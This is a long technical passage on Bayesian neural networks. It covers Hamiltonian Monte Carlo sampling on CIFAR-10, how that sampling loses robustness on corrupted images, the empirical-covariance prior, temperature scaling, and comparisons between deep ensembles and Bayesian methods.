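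## Near-exact Bayesian sampling against SGD

A BNN can score badly on a test because its posterior predicts badly or because the method used to approximate the posterior is inaccurate. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues tried to eliminate the second cause by sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), almost regardless of how much compute it took. They compared the averaged predictions with those of SGD-trained networks, keeping the posterior temperature at T = 1 in their main comparisons. They recommend HMC only as a tool for studying BNNs.

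### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

The Langevin step adds fresh noise at every gradient step, so the weights wander and take a long time to get anywhere new. HMC lets them travel in a consistent direction for much longer. It treats the weight setting w as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape whose height is the energy U(w), the negative log posterior. The particle also has a momentum m, with one component per weight, and its total energy is

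H(w, m) = U(w) + ½‖m‖²

One iteration of HMC goes as follows.

1. Draw every component of m from a standard Gaussian. This gives the particle a random push.
2. Simulate the motion with L leapfrog steps of size Δ. A leapfrog step updates the momentum by half a step, m ← m − (Δ/2)∇U(w), then the position by a full step, w ← w + Δm, then the momentum by another half step at the new position.
3. Accept the end point (w′, m′) with probability min(1, exp(H(w, m) − H(w′, m′))). After a rejection the particle returns to w, which counts once more as a sample.

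Exact motion would leave H unchanged, and the test would accept every end point. Leapfrog steps have a finite length, so H drifts. If it rises by 0.5, the test accepts with probability 0.61, and if it falls, the test always accepts. This correction removes the discretisation error that stochastic-gradient methods mostly leave in. (The pseudocode in the paper divides one log density by another at this point, which is evidently a misprint.)

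With L = 1, the update is the Langevin step with ε = Δ²/2, followed by the acceptance test. The benefit of HMC comes from making L large. Suppose the posterior of a single weight is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation α. The particle then swings back and forth, and after time t its position is

w cos(t/α) + αm sin(t/α)

At t = πα/2, a quarter of a period, the cosine is zero and the position is αm, which does not depend on the starting point. Since m was a fresh Gaussian draw, the new position is an independent sample from the posterior.

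Izmailov and colleagues used this trajectory length for their networks, with α set to the standard deviation of the prior. They argued that the prior determines the scale of the posterior for most weights, and they found that the sampled spread of most weights was close to the prior's. For their CIFAR-10 network, the prior variance was 1/5, so α is 0.447 and the trajectory length is 0.702. With steps of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps. If the sampler redrew the noise at each step, as the Langevin method does, the same number of steps would move a weight by only about 0.003 in total, less than 1% of the prior's standard deviation. Earlier attempts at HMC for neural networks had seldom used more than 100 leapfrog steps.

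The small step size was also necessary. In trial runs of 50 iterations, steps of 0.00001 gave an average acceptance probability of 72.2%, and steps fifty times larger gave 12.5%. Without the acceptance test, the averaged predictions from these runs had a test log-likelihood of −0.331 with the small steps and −0.895 with the large ones.

### Networks, data and computation

The image experiments used ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, modified to have a well-defined posterior. Standard versions contain batch normalization, which rescales a layer's values using averages over the current batch. The output for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, and the likelihood is no longer a product over separate images. Izmailov and colleagues replaced it with filter response normalization, which treats each image separately. They also left out data augmentation, the usual random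 shifting and flipping of training images, because randomly altered data have no clear likelihood. They replaced rectified linear units with a smooth function because a smoother energy landscape raised the acceptance rate.

The researchers trained every method on the same 40,960 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, a number that divides evenly across 512 of Google's TPU processors. They ran three chains from different random weights for 290 iterations each. They discarded the first 50 iterations of each chain as burn-in, the period when a chain is still moving away from its starting point, which left 240 samples per chain and 720 in total.

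Each leapfrog step computes the gradient over the whole training set, which takes as much work as one epoch (a full pass through the data). The whole run took 3 × 290 × 70,248 steps, equivalent to about 61 million epochs. The SGD-trained network took 500 epochs, and a deep ensemble of 50 such networks took 25,000. A single HMC sample took roughly an hour on the 512 processors.

The researchers did the same with two more datasets, using fewer samples or samples that took less computation. CIFAR-100 has similar photographs in a hundred classes, and HMC drew 120 samples there. IMDB consists of film reviews that a network must label positive or negative. HMC drew 1,200 samples there, for a text network that combines convolutional and recurrent layers. The other methods compared were mean-field variational inference and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the minibatch form of the Langevin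 step. The researchers tuned the main settings of each method, such as weight decay for SGD and prior variance for HMC, by validation accuracy.

### Whether the chains converged

Researchers can check whether chains with different starting points end up agreeing, but no test can prove that a sampler has reached the whole posterior, because the samples contain no evidence of regions that no chain has visited. The usual measure of agreement is R̂ ("R-hat"), roughly the variance of all chains' samples pooled together, divided by the average variance within a chain. It is close to 1 when the chains cover the same range and well above 1 when each is stuck in its own region.

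Izmailov and colleagues computed R̂ for every weight and for every predicted probability on the test set. R̂ was low for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling from different regions of weight space. Chains in different regions can still make the same predictions, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function the network computes. The predicted probabilities agreed better across chains, with R̂ below 1.1 for about 91% of them on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. With the amount of computation held fixed, two or three chains were only slightly better than one. They concluded that HMC mixes well in the space of predictions, meaning that one long chain finds nearly the same variety of functions as several.

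A threshold of 1.1 is fairly lenient here. With three chains of 240 samples, the chain averages can have a standard deviation of up to 0.28 times the standard deviation within a chain. Predictions vary a great deal between individual HMC samples. If the probability given to a class has a standard deviation of 0.4 within each chain, the averages of the three chains can differ by about 0.11 and still pass, which is enough to change the predicted class on an image where two classes have similar probabilities.

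Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, tested this on the publicly released HMC samples. They measured how often the averaged predictions of all three chains gave the same class. The chains agreed on 90% of images in the CIFAR-10 test set, but on fewer than 60% for some kinds of corrupted image. To see how much of this disagreement came from having a limited number of samples, they built artificial chains by drawing at random, with replacement, from the first chain's samples. The artificial chains agreed on more than 94% of images in every case. Sharma and colleagues infer that each real chain had missed parts of the posterior that affect predictions, and that additional chains would probably find more such parts.

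The 94% standard is somewhat high, because drawing at random treats the samples in a chain as independent, while successive HMC samples can resemble one another. Some of the disagreement may therefore be due to chains that were too short rather than stuck. Either way, the three chains don't determine the exact model average on corrupted images. "Near-exact" is a fair description of the predictions on familiar images, but it overstates how close they are to exact elsewhere. In the original study, one chain agreed with the average of the other two on 94.01% of ordinary test images and 86.00% of corrupted ones.

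### Results on familiar images

On the CIFAR-10 test set, HMC reached an accuracy of 89.64%, compared with 83.44% for a single SGD-trained network and 88.49% for the ensemble of 50. HMC made 37% fewer errors than the single network, and the ensemble made 30% fewer. These differences are large compared with the standard deviation between repeated runs, which was 0.25 percentage points for HMC, 1.14 for SGD and 0.10 for the ensemble.

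HMC also had the best test log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and IMDB, ahead of both the ensemble and the single network. The trial log-likelihood of −0.331 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.72 for the correct class. On IMDB, a single chain of only 80 samples reached a log-likelihood of −0.311 and an ECE of 0.029.

The methods ranked differently on calibration. SGD had the worst ECE on all three datasets. The other methods were fairly close together, though mean-field variational inference did particularly well on CIFAR-100. Plots of accuracy against confidence on CIFAR-10 show that the SGD-trained network was strongly overconfident, as Guo and colleagues had found for standard networks in 2017. HMC was somewhat underconfident, meaning it was right more often than its confidence implied. The deep ensemble and variational inference were the best calibrated.

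HMC therefore beat the ensemble on log-likelihood without being better calibrated. Its advantage probably comes from the entropy term of the log loss, meaning that it separates easy cases from hard ones better. This is only an inference, because ECE measures calibration only for the top class. The comparison with SGD is harder to interpret because the main comparison did not include an SGD-trained network with temperature scaling. Temperature scaling might have closed part of the gap in log-likelihood and most of the gap in ECE, but it could not have changed the six-point gap in accuracy because it leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

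The advantage also appeared on regression problems. Izmailov and colleagues took five small tabular datasets, such as one on the strength of concrete, and fitted a network with 50 hidden units to 20 random splits of each. HMC usually had the lowest prediction error and the highest log-likelihood, often by a wide margin. On the Boston housing data, two approximate Bayesian methods that need less computation had slightly lower prediction errors, but their log-likelihoods were much worse.

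Training without augmentation limits how far the image results carry over to ordinary practice. The restriction was needed to define the posterior, but it also applied to SGD, which people normally use with augmentation. The resulting networks are weak by the standards of CIFAR-10, where Sharma and colleagues report 95.61% accuracy for a larger network trained by SGD with a standard recipe.

HMC's lead over ensembles also depends on the setup. In what appears to be an earlier draft of the paper, Izmailov and colleagues trained the baselines on the full datasets while HMC still had only 40,960 images. They described SGLD and an ensemble of just ten networks as on par with HMC on accuracy, log-likelihood and ECE. Other settings also changed between the versions, but if 22% more training images are enough to close the gap, HMC's lead over a deep ensemble is modest. Its lead over a single SGD-trained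 network was large in both versions.

### How averaging corrects overconfidence

Each HMC sample was an overconfident network, but their averaged predictions were close to calibrated. For some test images, the probability given to the true class jumped between nearly 1 and nearly 0 from one sample to another.

Suppose ten sampled networks classify one photograph. Eight give the true class a probability of 0.99, and two give it 0.01. The mean is (8 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.01)/10 = 0.794.

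Whether the averaged prediction is calibrated depends on how the networks' errors overlap. Suppose ten networks each sort the same ten photographs into two classes, and each gets eight right and always has a confidence of 0.99. Each network is then overconfident by 0.19. If exactly two networks are wrong on each photograph, the average picks the right class every time with a confidence of 0.794, so it is underconfident. If all ten networks are wrong on the same two photographs, the average is the same as any one network, with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.99.

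Real samples lie between these extremes. The mild underconfidence of HMC on CIFAR-10 is consistent with posterior samples that make many of their mistakes on different images. This disagreement between networks also explains why HMC gained both accuracy and calibration. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that it is also why the BNNs in their experiments were not very sensitive to the width of the prior. A wide prior favours highly confident networks, but their average need not be overconfident.

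### The reversal on corrupted images

Researchers had expected BNNs to be especially useful when test images differ from the training images. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with the same networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the 16 standard corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. The accuracies below are averages over all corruptions and levels.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | Loss in percentage points |
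|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.64% | 70.91% | 18.7 |
| SGD, one network | 83.44% | 71.04% | 12.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.49% | 76.99% | 11.5 |
| SGLD | 89.32% | 78.80% | 10.5 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.45% | 75.40% | 11.1 |

HMC lost its six-point lead over SGD and finished six points behind the ensemble. HMC and SGD tied on average, given that the SGD result varied by 1.80 points from run to run, but at high severity a single SGD-trained network did better than the average of 720 HMC samples. HMC's log-likelihoods were also poor, and the ECE results were mixed. In the worst case the researchers highlight, the strongest pixelation, HMC classified 44% of images correctly and SGD 69%.

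Incomplete sampling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, even though the chains disagree on these images. SGLD, mean-field variational inference and ensembles all approximate the posterior more crudely, yet they did better. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the success of earlier Bayesian methods on corrupted data may have been a sign that those methods approximated the posterior poorly.

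The researchers reproduced the effect in a network small enough to examine closely, with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST digits. On clean digits, HMC and SGD were nearly equally accurate. When the test images had Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 added, the SGD-trained network classified about 60% of them correctly and a typical HMC sample about 20%. A single HMC sample fits the training data less closely than an SGD solution does. Averaging many samples makes up for this on clean images, but on very noisy ones the samples are too inaccurate for averaging to compensate. Sampling at a much lower temperature closed the gap in this small network.

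### Weights on pixels that are always black

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, looked for the cause. Under covariate shift, the inputs come from a different distribution than in training, but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

In MNIST, the corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. Consider a unit in the first hidden layer that computes φ(Σᵢ xᵢwᵢ + b), where xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, wᵢ is its weight and φ is a nonlinear function. If pixel k is in the corner, xₖwₖ is zero for every training image whatever the value of wₖ. The likelihood therefore doesn't depend on wₖ. If the prior treats the weights as independent, Bayes' rule gives

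p(wₖ, other weights | D) ∝ p(D | other weights) p(other weights) p(wₖ)

The last factor separates from the rest, so the posterior of wₖ equals its prior. More training data does not narrow it, and every posterior sample contains a new random draw of wₖ from its prior.

SGD with weight decay instead shrinks the same weight toward zero. The training labels contribute nothing to its gradient, so only the penalty λwₖ² changes it, multiplying wₖ by (1 − 2ηλ) at every step, where η is the learning rate. If 2ηλ is 0.0001, less than 1% of the initial value remains after 50,000 steps. The MAP value of the weight is exactly zero, because a zero-mean Gaussian prior peaks there. Without weight decay, the weight would stay at its random initial value, so the protection comes from the penalty.

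The difference in weights doesn't affect the outputs as long as the corner stays black. If noise turns the corner pixels grey, the SGD-trained network multiplies them by roughly zero, so they have almost no effect. Each sampled network in the BNN multiplies them by random numbers and passes the result to later layers. With 100 such pixels, weights with a standard deviation of 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the input to every first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 0.5 × √100 = 0.5.

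In a neural network, these random changes don't cancel in the average, even though the weights are as often positive as negative. They would cancel in a linear model, where the averaged prediction equals that of the MAP setting. Suppose a rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, receives −0.5 on a clean image and therefore outputs zero. If a disturbance adds 1 to this input in one sample and subtracts 1 in another, the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Their mean is 0.25, so the averaged output now depends on a pixel that carries no information about the digit.

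The posterior is correct given the prior and the training data. The data don't determine whether a bright corner matters, and under the prior it could matter a great deal. A person knows that it doesn't, but a prior that places an independent Gaussian on each weight cannot encode this knowledge. SGD also lacks evidence on this point, and it gives a sensible answer only because the prior's most probable value for each weight is zero.

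### From dead pixels to ordinary photographs

The argument has a more general form that does not require always-black pixels, which are rare in photographs, or weights tied to a single pixel. A convolutional network has no such weights because it applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose some weighted sum of the pixels has the same value in every training image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that, with independent Gaussian priors of equal variance on the first-layer weights and biases, the corresponding combination of weights and bias keeps its prior distribution, while the MAP solution sets it to zero.

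For example, if two neighbouring pixels are always equally bright in the training data, they contribute x(w₁ + w₂) to a unit's input, where x is their shared brightness. The data can determine the sum of the two weights but not their difference, which keeps its prior spread. If noise makes one pixel brighter than the other by d, the unit's input changes by d(w₁ − w₂)/2, which is random in the BNN and zero in the MAP setting. In convolutional networks, the same result holds for the small image patches that a filter covers.

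In real photographs neighbouring pixels are only nearly equal, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Bayesian linear regression gives a rough idea of how close to equal they must be for the problem to appear. With noise of variance 1, the posterior variance of the weight along a given direction is 1/(1/α² + ns²), where α² is the prior variance, n is the number of training examples and s is the typical size of the inputs along that direction. For α² = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the weight keeps two thirds of its prior variance when s = 0.01, but only 2% when s = 0.1. In a dataset of this size, the problem therefore appears only when the inputs are very nearly constant along a direction.

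The researchers tested the account directly on MNIST. They computed the principal components of the training images, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with the least variation, the HMC samples of the first-layer weights had almost exactly the prior's distribution, and the MAP weights were close to zero. They then added noise to test images along either the 50 directions with the most variation or the 50 with the least. The BNN and the MAP network handled noise along the high-variation directions about equally well. Noise along the low-variation directions barely affected the MAP network, but the BNN lost much of its accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the overall scores on corrupted images, because the noise was applied specifically to the directions that supposedly cause the problem.

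The results across corruptions also fit this explanation. Noise breaks the near-equalities between neighbouring pixels in the training data, while shifting, rotating or shearing an image mostly preserves them. On corrupted MNIST digits, BNNs were most competitive on these geometric changes and did badly on noise, fog and changes in brightness. On fog and brightness, a BNN with a Laplace prior, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, fell to the level of random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90% accuracy. Noise was also among the worst cases on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

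A result from Sharma and colleagues is also consistent with this mechanism, although they did not design the experiment to test it. They trained a network to its MAP setting on small regression datasets, then used HMC to sample some of the weights, in order of decreasing absolute value, while holding the rest fixed. Sampling more weights helped at first. After that, including more weights made no difference on test data that resembled the training data, but did harm on test data from a gap cut out of the middle of the training range. The last weights included were those that MAP training had left near zero, which is where weights without influence on the training data end up.

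The explanation fits some methods better than others. A deep ensemble avoids the problem because it averages approximate MAP settings, each with near-zero weights on the unused directions. Mean-field variational inference should in principle have the same problem as HMC. If a weight never affects the training likelihood, only the KL term of the objective matters, and that term is smallest when the fitted distribution equals the prior. The method's good result on CIFAR-10-C may reflect incomplete fitting, since the fit started from an SGD solution with variances well below the prior's. SGLD is harder to explain, because it targets the same posterior as HMC and was the most robust method in the table. The mechanism can account for the whole reversal only if SGLD's samples have much less spread than HMC's along the unused directions, although minibatch noise and finite steps would normally be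 expected to add spread.

### A prior matched to the inputs

If the prior's spread along unused directions causes the damage, a narrower prior along those directions should repair it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior that they call EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It gives the first-layer weights of each unit the distribution

N(0, aΣ + δI)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, a sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and δ is a small positive number that keeps the prior variance above zero. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the weights have prior variance av + δ. For a pixel that is always black, v is zero and the prior variance is only δ, so the weight stays close to zero in posterior samples, much as it does under weight decay. For convolutional networks, Σ is the covariance of the image patches. The researchers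 regard the prior as legitimate because it depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

They tested it with HMC on small networks, using a single chain of 100 iterations and keeping ordinary Gaussian priors on all later layers. A fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 both became clearly more robust, above all to noise. The MNIST network also did better on photographed house numbers, and the CIFAR-10 network did better on STL-10, another collection of photographs with nine of the same classes. In these tests the BNN became competitive with deep ensembles. Changing only the shape of the prior, to Laplace or Student-t, had not removed the weakness, and lowering the temperature to 0.01 brought little improvement on average.

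EmpCov only partly fixes the problem. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it made little difference alone, and the researchers had to add a prior that constrains the sum of the weights, which addresses corruptions that change the average brightness. EmpCov also acts only on the first layer, while the same problem can arise deeper in the network. If a hidden unit outputs zero on every training image, its outgoing weights stay at their prior, just as the weights attached to a pixel that is always black do. On CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, the BNN with the new prior was still less accurate than a single MAP network.

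## Whether the gain comes from the posterior or from averaging

The BNN's prediction averages 720 weight settings sampled by HMC, while the SGD-trained network is a single network whose confidence has not been corrected. Since averaging helps any collection of networks, HMC's lead over a single network does not show that the posterior is a good source of networks to average. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of 50 SGD-trained networks achieved about four fifths of HMC's accuracy gain over a single network.

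Researchers can separate the effect of the posterior from the effect of averaging by improving the baseline. They can correct the single network's confidence, average several SGD-trained networks, or compare ensembles of SGD-trained networks with ensembles of BNNs.

### Correcting a single network's confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. Temperature scaling divides all the logits z by one positive number τ before turning them into probabilities:

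p(class c) = exp(z_c/τ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/τ)

The symbol τ distinguishes this number from the posterior temperature T. Suppose a network's logits for a photograph are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "horse".

| | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 1 (uncorrected) | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| τ = 2 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

The predicted class is "cat" in both rows, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in order. The correction lowers the log-likelihood from −0.143 to −0.408 if the photograph shows a cat, and raises it from −2.143 to −1.408 if it shows a dog. Over many photographs with these logits, each showing a cat or a dog, τ = 2 gives the higher average log-likelihood if fewer than 73.5% show cats.

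In practice, practitioners choose τ to maximise log-likelihood on held-out images. The log-likelihood is concave in 1/τ, so a one-dimensional search finds the best value. At that value, the average logit of the correct class equals the average logit expected under the network's probabilities. Because this is a single condition on the whole held-out set, it removes general overconfidence but can't help a network that is overconfident on blurred photographs and underconfident on sharp ones.

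A model average can treat such images differently. Suppose the SGD-trained network gives the logits above for two photographs, and other networks agree with it on the first but disagree on the second. Temperature scaling with τ = 2 lowers the confidence on both to 0.665, while averaging leaves the first near 0.867 and lowers only the second. Temperature scaling can therefore close the part of the gap that comes from uniform overconfidence, but it can't close the gap in accuracy and does little for the part that comes from the average being better at telling easy images from hard ones.

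The correction takes little computation, but it needs labeled data that the network has not trained on. Kalampalikis and colleagues note that even simple corrections can overfit those data. More flexible ones can fail outright. Matrix scaling replaces the single number with a full linear map of the logits, which has 10,100 parameters for a hundred classes, and in their tests the fit on CIFAR-100 did not converge. They propose training the correction together with the network, at a lower learning rate, which removes the need for held-out data. On three image datasets, the jointly trained corrections generally matched or beat those fitted separately.

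### Comparing methods after the correction

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after fitting the best temperature for each method, including ensembles, because the ranking of methods can otherwise be arbitrary. They call the corrected score the calibrated log-likelihood. To estimate it without a separate validation set, they split the test set in half at random, fit the temperature on each half, score the other, and average over five splits.

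The correction removed much of the apparent Bayesian advantage. Ashukha and colleagues compared single SGD-trained networks with four approximations to a BNN: variational inference, a Laplace approximation (a Gaussian centred on the trained weights), dropout left on at prediction time, and SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training. Once every method had its best temperature, the single network matched all of these except SWAG in most cases on three of their architectures.

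One of their experiments shows that the uncorrected score can be misleading. Test-time augmentation gives each network a randomly cropped or flipped copy of the image and averages the predictions. On ImageNet, it made deep ensembles more accurate but lowered their log-likelihood, because the heavy cropping made their confidence less well calibrated. After temperature scaling, the augmented ensembles also had a better log-likelihood than the ones without augmentation.

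Test-time augmentation also helps separate the effect of averaging from that of the posterior, because it averages one trained network's predictions over augmented copies of the input and uses no distribution over weights. On ImageNet, it performed nearly as well as a plain deep ensemble with the same number of forward passes. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout, even when combined with augmentation, did only about as well as one augmented network on every dataset. This is fairly direct evidence that much of the gain from low-compute Bayesian methods comes from averaging rather than from anything specific to the posterior.

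The same paper warns against comparing models by how well their confidence separates their own errors from their correct predictions. Each model makes different errors, so each AUROC is measured on a different task. A very accurate network may score worse because its only remaining errors are hard to detect. This problem doesn't apply to OOD detection, where every model separates the same two sets of images.

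### How many ensemble members a method is worth

Differences in log-likelihood are hard to interpret across datasets, so Ashukha and colleagues convert them into a number of networks. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method is the size of the smallest deep ensemble with at least the same calibrated log-likelihood, interpolated between whole numbers. If ensembles of two and three networks score −0.170 and −0.160, and a Bayesian method that averages 50 samples scores −0.165, then averaging those 50 samples is equivalent to an ensemble of 2.5 networks.

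To measure this scale, they trained 128 networks for each architecture on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 50 on ImageNet. Most methods needed dozens of samples to match only a few independently trained networks. Variational inference, the Laplace approximation and dropout did worst, and SWAG did better. All four stay near one solution, and adding more samples eventually stopped improving their results.

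On the CIFAR datasets, cyclical SGLD and snapshot ensembling kept improving almost in proportion to the number of samples. Both raise and lower the learning rate in cycles so that the weights leave one region and settle in another. Cyclical SGLD, a form of stochastic-gradient MCMC, adds noise to sample from the posterior, while snapshot ensembling runs ordinary SGD and saves the weights at the end of each cycle. Snapshot ensembling usually performed better, although it trained each saved network for longer. The noise seems to have contributed little. Ashukha and colleagues added it in only 3 of every 50 epochs because this predicted much better on CIFAR-10 than the 10 epochs that the method's inventors had used.

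On average, the cyclical methods and a related snapshot method matched deep ensembles with two to five times fewer training epochs on the CIFAR datasets. But they needed many more saved networks, so prediction took up to 25 times more compute for the same quality.

These results don't rule out a benefit from the exact posterior. The networks used batch normalization and data augmentation, so their posterior was not well defined. For variational inference on the CIFAR datasets, Ashukha and colleagues multiplied most of the KL term by 0.0001 or 0.00001, which makes the fitted distribution far narrower than Bayes' rule requires. They compared deep ensembles with Bayesian methods as people use them in practice, which are some distance from the exact posterior at T = 1.

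### Whether a deep ensemble is itself Bayesian

If deep ensembles approximate the posterior, their success counts in favour of Bayesian averaging. If they don't, they offer a rival explanation for it. The Bayesian reading, which Wilson and Izmailov defend, has a simple mathematical form. An ensemble of K networks with weights w₁, …, w_K uses the distribution

q(w) = (1/K) Σₖ δ(w − wₖ)

where δ is a spike of zero width. Averaging predictions over q gives exactly the ensemble's prediction.

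Averaging a finite set of posterior samples uses the same formula as averaging an ensemble of SGD-trained networks, so the formula alone does little to distinguish them. But SGD may not reach each region of the posterior in proportion to its probability, and adding networks does not correct this. Suppose the posterior has two regions, one with 90% of the probability and one with 10%, whose networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. The Bayesian average is 0.83. If SGD ends in each region equally often, the ensemble's average is 0.55.

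In *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) measured how far each method's class probabilities on CIFAR-10 were from HMC's, using the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had released. The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than a single network was. Three methods that stay near one solution (SWAG, dropout and a recent form of variational inference called iVON) were closer still, and ensembles of SWAG or iVON networks were closest. The ordering was similar on corrupted images, where the HMC reference is less trustworthy because its chains disagree.

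On this evidence, deep ensembles are a mediocre approximation to the posterior but still predict well, and they were much more accurate than HMC on corrupted images. Closeness to the posterior therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for their success, though the small regression problem that Wilson and Izmailov studied shows that an ensemble can both approximate the posterior closely and predict well.

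### Ensembles of Bayesian neural networks

A more direct test starts from a deep ensemble and replaces each network's single set of weights with a distribution around it. If the posterior around each solution contains useful information, the new ensemble should predict better. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues ran this test in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025). They used two kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, one on CIFAR-100, a small language model that classifies film reviews, and a network that predicts the energy of molecules.

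They trained each model 30 times from different random starts and then fitted three approximate posteriors around every trained network:

- SWAG continues SGD at a constant learning rate, for 100 epochs in most cases, and fits a Gaussian to the weights saved after each epoch.
- The last-layer Laplace approximation treats only the final layer as uncertain. It places a Gaussian on the trained weights, which is wide in directions where the loss is flat and narrow where it is steep.
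- A refined version bends this Gaussian with a series of learned transformations so that it fits the posterior more closely.

They then drew 30 random combinations for each ensemble size and compared plain ensembles with ensembles of these BNNs. The Bayesian ensembles used 200 weight samples in total. The table gives test log-likelihoods for the smaller image network; higher values (closer to zero) are better.

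| Networks | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, SWAG | CIFAR-10, Laplace | CIFAR-100, plain | CIFAR-100, SWAG | CIFAR-100, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.222 | −0.180 | −0.208 | −1.022 | −0.960 | −0.997 |
| 2 | −0.175 | −0.160 | −0.171 | −0.885 | −0.863 | −0.884 |
| 5 | −0.151 | −0.149 | −0.154 | −0.799 | −0.802 | −0.813 |
| 10 | −0.143 | −0.145 | −0.149 | −0.770 | −0.782 | −0.792 |
| 20 | −0.139 | −0.143 | −0.146 | −0.755 | −0.772 | −0.779 |

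With one network, both Bayesian methods improved on plain training, though SWAG's gain on CIFAR-10 was slightly smaller than the gain from training a second network and averaging the two. With ten networks, plain ensembles did best on both datasets. Across all the tasks, plain training had the worst average rank on log-likelihood with one network but the best with ten and twenty. The main exception was the molecular task, where some Bayesian ensembles stayed marginally ahead.

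The differences at 20 networks are small, and the reported standard errors understate their uncertainty. Two random selections of 20 networks from the same 30 share about 13 networks, so the standard errors don't measure how much the result would vary with newly trained networks. The stronger evidence for the reversal is that it recurs across datasets and methods.

Jordahn and colleagues checked several explanations and found that drawing more than 200 samples didn't help. Giving better networks more weight evidently wouldn't help either, because the weighting that worked best on validation data was almost exactly equal across networks. Shrinking the fitted Gaussians helped in nearly every case, so they were too wide for use in an ensemble. For SWAG on CIFAR-10 with five or ten networks, an intermediate width beat both the full Gaussian and the plain ensemble, so some spread around each solution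 can be useful.

Part of SWAG's benefit also comes from moving the centre of the distribution. This centre is the average of the weights saved during the extra epochs, and it can be used as a single network without the Gaussian. An ensemble of 20 of these networks scored −0.134 on CIFAR-10, better than the plain ensemble (−0.139) and the SWAG ensemble (−0.143). For a single network, though, adding the Gaussian improved the score from −0.210 to −0.180.

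### Why calibrated members can make a worse ensemble

Jordahn and colleagues tuned each BNN for its own log-likelihood, and they suggest that this may have hurt the ensembles. In the earlier example of ten networks, with exactly two wrong on each photograph, members with a confidence of 0.99 gave the true class an average probability of 0.794. If the members had a calibrated confidence of 0.80, the average would be (8 × 0.80 + 2 × 0.20)/10 = 0.68. Both ensembles classify every photograph correctly, so a calibrated ensemble would have a confidence of 1, and the overconfident members bring the average closer to that.

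The calibration errors fit this account. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of plain networks fell from 0.066 for a single network to 0.019 when two were averaged, then rose to 0.049 with twenty. With SWAG, the ECE rose from 0.020 for a single model to 0.079 for twenty. Averaging lowers confidence and raises accuracy, so these increases most likely reflect underconfidence.

Jordahn and colleagues compare log-likelihoods without fitting a temperature to each ensemble, as Ashukha and colleagues recommend, so it is unclear how much of the plain ensemble's lead would remain after that correction. With twenty networks each, the three ensembles in the table have accuracies of 79.2% to 79.4% on CIFAR-100, so the gap in log-likelihood may well be mostly due to calibration. A temperature τ below 1 would sharpen the underconfident averages and could remove much of the gap. The Bayesian ensembles could plausibly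 tie with the plain one, but it would be surprising if they came out clearly ahead.

The ensembles of BNNs had a higher AUROC for OOD detection at every size. With ten or more networks, however, the margin was very small, and their log-likelihood on familiar data was worse. The best approximation for detecting unfamiliar inputs also varied across datasets and models.

A plain ensemble needs less computation and memory than a SWAG ensemble. Training 20 of the smaller image networks for up to 100 epochs each takes 2,000 epochs, and every prediction takes 20 forward passes. A SWAG ensemble of the same size takes 4,000 epochs and 200 forward passes, and stores roughly 100 times as many numbers. Jordahn and colleagues also tried 21 learning rates for every network, which brings the total to 44,000 epochs, enough to train 440 ordinary networks. The last-layer Laplace approximation needs much less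 computation, since only the final layer is sampled repeatedly. Jordahn and colleagues recommend it where memory allows only a few networks, and a larger plain ensemble otherwise.

None of this tests the exact posterior, because all three approximations are crude and two of them treat all the weights before the last layer as known exactly. In Izmailov and colleagues' main experiment, HMC did slightly better than an ensemble of 50, so the finding is limited to approximations that are practical to compute.

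### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Few people can train a large model from scratch, so most fine-tune a pretrained one. This changes the comparison because all members of an ensemble then usually start from the same weights. Seligmann and colleagues were the first to systematically evaluate Bayesian methods in this setting. They used tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways. One task is to identify animals in photographs from new camera locations, and another is to predict the ratings in product reviews by people who wrote none of the training reviews.

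They fine-tuned convolutional networks on three image tasks and DistilBERT, a compact language model, on two text tasks. To see the direction of miscalibration, they removed the absolute values from the ECE formula. The result is overall accuracy minus average confidence, however the predictions are binned, and it is negative for an overconfident model.

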